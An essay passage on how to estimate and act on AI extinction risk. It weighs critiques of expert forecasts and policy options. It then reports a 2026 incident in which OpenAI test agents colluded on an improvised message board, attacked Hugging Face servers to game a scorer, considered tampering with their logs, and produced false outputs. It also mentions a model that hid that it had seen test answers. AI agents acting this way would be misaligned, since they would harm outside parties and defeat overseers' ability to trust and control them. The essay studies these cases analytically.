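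Once a prominent person publishes a figure, others may settle near it, and their agreement can look like confirmation. If the first figure had been 0.1% instead of 5%, titotal suggests, 0.1% might have become the moderate view. These are good reasons to distrust the estimates, but they do not show that the true risk is low. When policymakers hear that a figure could be a hundred times too high or too low, they mainly learn how uncertain it is.

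### Who chose the question

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticised the people who study existential risk and the values built into their definitions. Both worked in the field themselves, Zoe Cremer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They argued that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts:

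- transhumanism, which values technologically enhanced successors to present-day humans
- total utilitarianism, which aims for the largest possible sum of well-being
- strong longtermism, which gives overriding importance to the distant future

Few people hold all three views. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association found that 90% of its members were men. Research on existential risk was concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its funding came from a few billionaires. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

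Values affect these probabilities because they help decide what people count as a catastrophe. Bostrom's later writing treats a permanent failure to reach the highest level of technology as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp pointed out that this would include a world where people live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology. Suppose two people agree that extinction has a 2% chance and such a world an 8% chance. Someone who counts both as existential catastrophes would report a risk of 10%, while someone who counts only extinction would report 2%.

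Cremer and Kemp accepted that a view can be right even if few people hold it, but they objected to a small group using its own values to choose risks for everyone. They wanted researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having, and they wanted citizens to deliberate about which risks to take.

The later tournaments partly answer the complaint about definitions, because they counted deaths and survivors and did not require participants to have a view on the ideal future. They do less to answer the complaint about membership, because many of the experts had ties to effective altruism. The surveys of AI researchers reach far beyond that group and still produce medians of 5% to 10%, which is some evidence that the worry does not depend on those ties.

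Researchers in the field had made similar criticisms of its methods. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, proposed ranking the methods behind each estimate. Beard and two colleagues (2020) found that researchers often kept citing poorly made estimates when better ones existed. In 2024 *An Anthology of Global Risk*, a collection from the same field, reprinted Cremer and Kemp's paper. The reprint shows some openness to criticism, though acting on the criticism would be harder.

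A group's social make-up does not show which way its members are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think an insular community exaggerates the danger and asks for too many restrictions, but Cremer and Kemp complained that the same community was too reluctant to restrict AI. They noted that Ord ranked AI as the largest risk but recommended research into safe versions of it rather than delaying or halting it. They also noted that people in the field were more willing to ban dangerous biological experiments.

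### Deciding without an agreed number

A government still has to do something, and doing nothing is also a choice. Suppose that it could delay the development of more powerful AI by one year. The delay would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction but cost five million lives, mainly because new medicines would arrive later. It could also require companies to report serious incidents, which would remove a thousandth of the risk and cost the equivalent of 2,000 lives. The table gives the expected number of lives saved, minus the cost, with eight billion people alive. (All the inputs are invented.)

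| Policy | If the risk is 0.1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One-year delay | −4.2 million | +75 million |
| Incident reporting | +6,000 | +798,000 |

On expected value, the delay is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 0.625%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk at 0.38% and should therefore oppose the delay, while the median AI expert put it at 3% and should support it. A government that can't choose between 0.1% and 10% can use a weighted average of the two. It should then delay if it gives the 10% figure more than about 5% of the weight.

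Narayanan and Kapoor object to this because a high estimate with little evidence behind it can decide the matter. In their longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that the effects of each policy are as uncertain as the risk, including whether a policy would raise or lower it. The example supports their point. If the delay removed only a hundredth of the risk, the break-even point would rise to 6.25%. If the delay increased the risk, say by giving the lead to a more reckless country, it would be a mistake at 10% as well as at 0.1%.

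A strict precautionary rule would forbid an activity that might cause grave harm until somebody shows that it is safe. It would require the delay whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, so people wouldn't have to agree on a number. However, it would also require the delay at one in a billion, and would keep extending it, because nobody can prove that a superintelligence would be safe. The rule could also forbid the delay itself, because the delay would lead to millions of deaths. Most people would avoid these results by ignoring risks below some threshold, but then they need to estimate the probability again.

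Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out precaution. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they ask for a stronger justification the more a measure acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A delay passed by a legislature would follow the normal process, but whether it would restrict people who are not directly responsible depends on the danger. A company is not directly responsible when a terrorist misuses a tool it sells, but it would be responsible if its own machine escaped control.

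Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Incident reporting meets this standard, and they also recommend whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more research. The delay does not, because it does harm if the risk is 0.1%.

But going ahead without a delay fails the same test, since it does enormous harm if the risk is 10%. The rule therefore excludes both options unless someone adds that governments should leave people free in cases of doubt. A different rule is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case regret. Delaying when the risk is 0.1% loses 4.2 million lives, and failing to delay when it is 10% loses 75 million, so this rule favours the delay.

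The safe policies may also do too little. If the risk is 10%, incident reporting saves about a ninetieth as many lives as the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a broader set of measures, which they call resilience, to do much more. Their main example is computer security, where tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and defenders benefited because they could use them too. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, which society can survive and learn from, but less so for extinction, where resilience helps only if it stops a smaller failure from growing.

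It also assumes that AI is like earlier technologies, which is the kind of reference class choice they had rejected in forecasts. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that their policies may be right but denies that AI is continuous with the past just because its effects have been gradual so far.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recommends "optionality", which means preparing governments to respond well in a broad range of scenarios. For example, a government would acquire the power to delay AI but use it only if evidence showed that the risk was 10%.

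If the government gives the two figures equal weight, delaying now saves an expected 35.4 million lives, and waiting for the evidence saves 37.5 million, provided the evidence comes in time. Waiting is better only if the chance that the evidence comes too late is below about 6%. If the government gives the higher figure a weight of only 10%, waiting is better as long as that chance is below about a half. So a government that thinks the risk is probably low has a good reason to wait, but only if it also has some reason to expect the evidence to come in time.

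### Acting before the evidence is firm

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because AI is improving quickly, while evidence about its risks appears slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

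More than 100 experts contributed to the report, guided by a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The contributors dealt with the dilemma by setting out what is known and where the gaps are, without recommending specific policies. They drew on scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. They consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. Kapoor was one of the writers and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but the report does not necessarily represent the views of either.

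This restraint probably made it easier for people who disagree so much to work on the same document. It also leaves the hardest decision to governments, because a list of plausible scenarios does not show how much to give up for protection against the worst one. The report is more definite about preparation. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, it calls for stronger critical infrastructure and for institutions that can respond to new threats.

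Casper and colleagues think governments can avoid part of the dilemma by making laws that produce evidence. They distinguish rules about what developers may do, which are like a ban on a food ingredient, from rules about how they do it, which are like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to hesitate over the first kind of rule but to adopt the second kind quickly.

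They also warn against treating a clean record as proof of safety. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. By the calculation used earlier for forecasts, nine successes rule out only failure rates above about 28%. They add that companies control much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause.

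There is more agreement about policies that gather evidence than about any of the probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor adopted the phrase "evidence-seeking policies" in 2025. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of common ground among an international group of AI researchers, called for governments to set up reporting by the leading developers. Such rules impose a small enough burden to be worthwhile whether the probability of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. But by 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the US federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency or auditing, even though both camps wanted it.

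## Whether the behaviour of today's AI systems tests the early arguments

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argued that if companies build a superintelligence with anything like present methods, its goals will be very different from ours, and it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those goals. By then, people could observe machines that held conversations, wrote programs and carried out plans.

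Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the book ignores most of what people had observed. They have a stake in the question because they founded the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world. They wrote that if the book's theory predicts only what future superintelligences will do, and nothing about weaker systems, it is "functionally unfalsifiable". They thought the book's methods were closer to theology than to science.

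### No predictions, or wrong ones?

Barnett and colleagues mostly complain that the theory predicts nothing before the disaster. But they also argue that it predicted something that did not happen. They say the theory "would most naturally predict" AI plots to kill everyone, and point out that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting. If the absence of plots counts against the theory, then the theory does predict something about present systems.

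A forum user, S.K., replied in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of a failed prediction, but it strengthens the first complaint, because it means we can learn little from years of harmless behaviour.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the theory has already made correct predictions. Barnett and colleagues quote a list from the book's online appendix. It includes models that, in invented scenarios, blackmailed someone or chose to kill someone, a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks, a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", another that became extremely flattering after an update, and chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think one would expect such behaviour from machines with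 "alien drives".

Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is something humans do. S.K. answers with a stranger case, in which one version of ChatGPT developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it online. But whether the faults are human or alien may not matter much, because a blackmailer with human motives would still be dangerous if he were far more capable than everyone else.

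Whether a theory can be tested also depends on its rival. In 2010, many people doubted that machines would soon be able to reason about almost any subject. Yudkowsky's side made the risky prediction that they would, and it has turned out well. Barnett and colleagues also expect AI to become very powerful, but they think people will make it safe along the way. If both sides predict the same things until very late, the evidence before then has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and supports neither side. Barnett and colleagues would then have no more evidence for their optimism than Yudkowsky and Soares have for the claim in their book's title. Still, near-certainty is hard to justify when a claim is hard to check, and the title is very confident.

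### What people wrote down beforehand

Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares explain events only after they happen. They say the two neither anticipated language models nor predicted that AI this capable would be so easy to make friendly. Failing to predict these things does not mean they predicted the opposite, but it does suggest the theory was vague about everything short of superintelligence. The complaint is easier to judge if we separate what earlier writers said about weaker machines from what readers have since inferred.

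The most recent prediction comes from *AI 2027*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, whose author works with the group behind that scenario, *AI 2027* argued that chatbots seemed harmless because they had mainly learned to imitate people. It predicted that companies would next train them to complete long tasks by themselves, which would give them goals based on succeeding at those tasks.

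| What weaker machines would do | Written down beforehand? | What people had seen by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Score well in ways that defeat the purpose of the task | Yes, by Wiener in 1960 | Models often cheat on tests |
| Behave well until they are powerful | Yes, by Yudkowsky and colleagues in 2010, as a possibility | Most behave well, as safe machines also would |
| Acquire access and resources | Partly. Omohundro named the aim in 2008, and readers later applied it to chatbots | Agents did this in July 2026 |
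| Resist being switched off | Partly. Good imagined it in 1970, but for an ultraintelligent machine | Some did in invented scenarios, but in July 2026 some agents ended their own runs |
| Pursue success in unintended ways after training on long tasks | Yes, in *AI 2027* | The events of July 2026 fit this |

Wiener's prediction has held up best, and it doesn't require the machine to be smarter than people. It is also the least distinctive, because Barnett and colleagues accept that AI systems cheat in this way and call it concerning.

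Good behaviour is the hardest result to interpret. If bad behaviour confirms the early arguments and good behaviour might be a disguise, no behaviour could count against them. Defenders can avoid this by specifying how capable a machine must be before it can hide its goals. Machines below that level should misbehave openly, and visible misbehaviour should become rarer as machines get better at hiding it. But Barnett and colleagues also expect misbehaviour to become rarer, because developers find problems and fix them, so a decline would not show which view is right. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

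### Cookies and evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because its makers trained it until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues answered that one could raise the same doubt about anyone. In their example, a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

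The comparison with a colleague who brings cookies works because we know a lot about colleagues. Poisoners and generous people both bring cookies that look good, so good-looking cookies barely change the odds that a colleague is a poisoner. We eat them because very few people are poisoners. We have no such record for superintelligences, so how far to trust a machine that seems friendly depends on what a person believed before meeting it.

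Yudkowsky and Soares start from the view that training will give machines unpredictable goals, and they support it with a comparison to evolution. Evolution selected our ancestors for having offspring, but nobody could easily have predicted that the result would be a species that likes ice cream.

Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can change only genes, which hold far less information than a brain and nothing an animal learns during its life. They argue that training adjusts every connection in an artificial neural network directly, so its results should be much easier to predict. They compare training to raising a child in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, since the child will very probably come to think so too. S.K. objects that societies have had much less success teaching people that sex outside marriage is wrong.

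Barnett and colleagues are right about the mechanism, but being able to predict what a machine will learn from training helps only if developers know what that training rewards.

### Looking behind the behaviour

Researchers can look for goals a model may be hiding by putting it in a situation where those goals should affect its behaviour. Anthropic built a hypothetical scenario in which several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares included it in their list. An experiment like this shows what a model can do, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use, and the model may respond to signs that it is in a test.

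To find out whether self-preservation is the reason, researchers need to compare the same scenario with and without a threat to the model. Suppose that a model does harm in 40% of runs when somebody is about to replace it and in 2% when nobody is. The threat is then clearly a large part of the explanation. If the second figure is 35%, the model is probably responding to something else, such as the way the story invites a dramatic ending. (These figures are invented.)

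Researchers can also examine what happens inside the model. Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, came across the answers to a test while taking it on a badly configured machine. Anthropic happened to be running a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. According to Astral Codex Ten, the translation showed the model working out how to hide what it had done.

This is better evidence than any description the model might have given of itself, since the model had no indication that the tool was running. But it is a single case, and it depends on the translation being accurate. On another occasion Mythos got onto the open internet and then posted details of its method on public websites, which would be unexpected from a system trying to hide its actions.

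### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a model working on a problem, had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. It left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers because it wanted to see what the models could do.

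The agents found ways around both restrictions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that between 8 and 13 July about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Nobody had told them to attack the company. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

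METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags by cheating, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

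OpenAI's data also suggest that unsolved problems set this off. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved problem was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700). METR found that many of these agents had been given problems that were impossible to solve as intended, which the makers of ExploitGym had not realised.

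OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall by more than a factor of 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This is a useful control, because it shows how much the behaviour depends on the setting. It doesn't show that the tendency has gone. If a model attacked something in one run in 20 without the usual instructions and one in 2,000 with them, a million runs would still produce 500 attacks. (These rates are also invented.)

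OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training had rewarded it. Both sides of the argument about training can find support in this. The model learned what its training rewarded, as Barnett and colleagues would expect, but this was not what its makers wanted, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect.

### How well it fits the predictions

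The agents gathered passwords and access useful for many purposes. OpenAI reports that some stopped thinking about their own problems and worked for what they called the "swarm". This fits the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims.

The evidence on self-preservation is less clear. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs or risked failing their problems to gather information for the others. Under the theory, survival is useful to a machine only when it serves the machine's goal, so this behaviour may fit the theory even though it seems to contradict the idea that a machine will protect itself. Many of these agents also had little to lose, since they had nearly run out of time or thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway.

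At least 20% of the agents METR studied expressed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained some false output. The false outputs METR found were small, obvious tests. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents rarely seemed to want to deceive humans and were instead trying to fool the automatic scorer. This is some evidence against a hidden plan to escape human control, but agents could use the same skill on people.

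Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Another agent hesitated over doing "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but carried on after a different agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Recognising that the attack was wrong did not reliably stop agents from taking part.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They relied on AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable", to analyse about 1,300 very long records. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential material, though METR said that, apart from what the report noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Their agreement also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are two of the questions that matter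 most here.

### How each camp read it

Astral Codex Ten rejected the objection that the AI was only doing what OpenAI had asked, replying, "But that's how misalignment was always going to work!" In the story of the paperclip maximiser, the machine also does what somebody asked. Pueyo, in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, wrote that the AI's behaviour was exactly what people predicting doom had expected, and that it made their other predictions more likely. One of the investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

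SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* notes that OpenAI had told the model to pursue advanced hacking, and that cybersecurity experts doubted it could have "gone rogue" without a flaw in the testing environment. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist, told Scientific American that such testing was normal but that the models' ability had changed. He still expected people to look back on the incident as a turning point.

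Some people who worry about AI also urged caution about drawing conclusions. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* quotes the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thought the incident did not show that current methods of aligning AI do not work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied them to some of the models, but said he did not know whether they would have prevented the attack.

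The limited damage reassured some people, but Astral Codex Ten compares this to taking comfort from the light rain at the edge of a hurricane. The comparison is fair if later incidents are likely to be worse, but it assumes that they will be. We know that hurricanes get worse after the first light rain because we have seen many of them, and we lack comparable experience with AI.

The incident also bears on whether people will get more than one chance to make AI safe. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to defeat humanity, and that the methods must then work the first time on an AI that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between these two kinds of AI. They say that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not take over the world, and that AI will pass through a similar stage, when people can still correct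 mistakes.

The agents of July 2026 seem to belong in that middle stage. They could break into a company but could not prevent OpenAI from stopping them, and OpenAI then changed its training and monitoring. This supports Barnett and colleagues, provided that people act on what they see. An OpenAI team had noticed activity on an earlier message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know what it meant.

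### A worked update

In the 2023 project that paired worried experts with sceptics, the two groups finished with median estimates of 20% and 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The table applies Bayes' rule to both figures.

| Likelihood ratio | Worried group | Sceptics | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11.1% | 0.06% | 11.1 |
| 1 (no change) | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 |
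| 2 | 33.3% | 0.24% | 33.1 |
| 10 | 71.4% | 1.2% | 70.2 |
| 208 | 98.1% | 20% | 78.1 |

With a likelihood ratio of 2, the worried group's odds rise from 1 to 4 (20%) to 1 to 2 (33%). The sceptics' odds also double, but their probability reaches only 0.24%. The gap between the two groups therefore grows by 13 percentage points, even though they agree completely about the evidence. The sceptics would need a ratio of about 208 to reach the worried group's starting probability, which is equivalent to nearly eight independent observations with a ratio of 2 each. Eight incidents at companies that train their models in similar ways would not be independent, so together they would provide weaker evidence.

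How much an event can raise someone's estimate also depends on how much it surprises them. Their probability of catastrophe after the event can't exceed their earlier probability divided by the probability they had given to the event. Someone at 20% who was already 95% sure that something like the July attack would happen can move to about 21% at most. So it makes sense that Astral Codex Ten calls the attack predictable and finds it hard to understand anyone who changed their mind because of it. A sceptic who started at 0.12% and had given such an attack a 5% chance could move much further in relative terms, but still to no more than 2.4%.

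The later steps of the argument set another limit. Suppose that the sceptic gives a 6% chance to developers continuing to build machines with goals that nobody intended, and a 2% chance to catastrophe if they do, and thinks it impossible otherwise. These multiply to 0.12%. Even if incidents made the sceptic certain of the first step, the total would rise only to 2%, a likelihood ratio of about 17. To go further, the sceptic would need evidence that such machines could defeat everyone who tried to stop them. (The 6% and the 2% are invented.)

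### Why they disagree about the ratio

The two sides disagree mostly about how probable the evidence would be in a safe world. Suppose both think an attack like July's had a 60% chance of happening by 2026 if catastrophe is coming. A worried person may think well-designed machines rarely do such things, and give the attack a 20% chance in a safe world. The ratio of the two chances is then 3, which raises a 20% probability of catastrophe to 43%. A sceptic may think any model will attack something if a company trains it to win, gives it impossible hacking problems and leaves out safeguards. If the sceptic gives the attack a 50% chance in a safe world, the ratio is 1.2, which raises a 0.12% probability of catastrophe to about 0.14%.

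People also describe the evidence differently depending on which agents they count. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 used the message board, so most took no part. But METR found that over 90% of the agents already active on the board when the attack began quickly joined it. The behaviour therefore looks unusual among all the agents launched, but almost automatic among those active on the board. Both descriptions are correct, but many of the agents that took no part probably never found the board, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what they would have done there.

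The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more across the major AI companies, which makes it harder to dismiss the July incident as a single badly run test. But companies now run so many agents that even a low failure rate could produce a long list of failures, and people hear about failures much more often than about uneventful runs.

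If the two sides agree on a test before they know the result, they have less room to choose a likelihood ratio that suits them. The sceptics in the 2023 project agreed to test whether an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off without human help, and they treated this test as worth a likelihood ratio of about 10. The July agents acquired resources, but FAI's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that they did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's systems, so the incident did not meet the condition.
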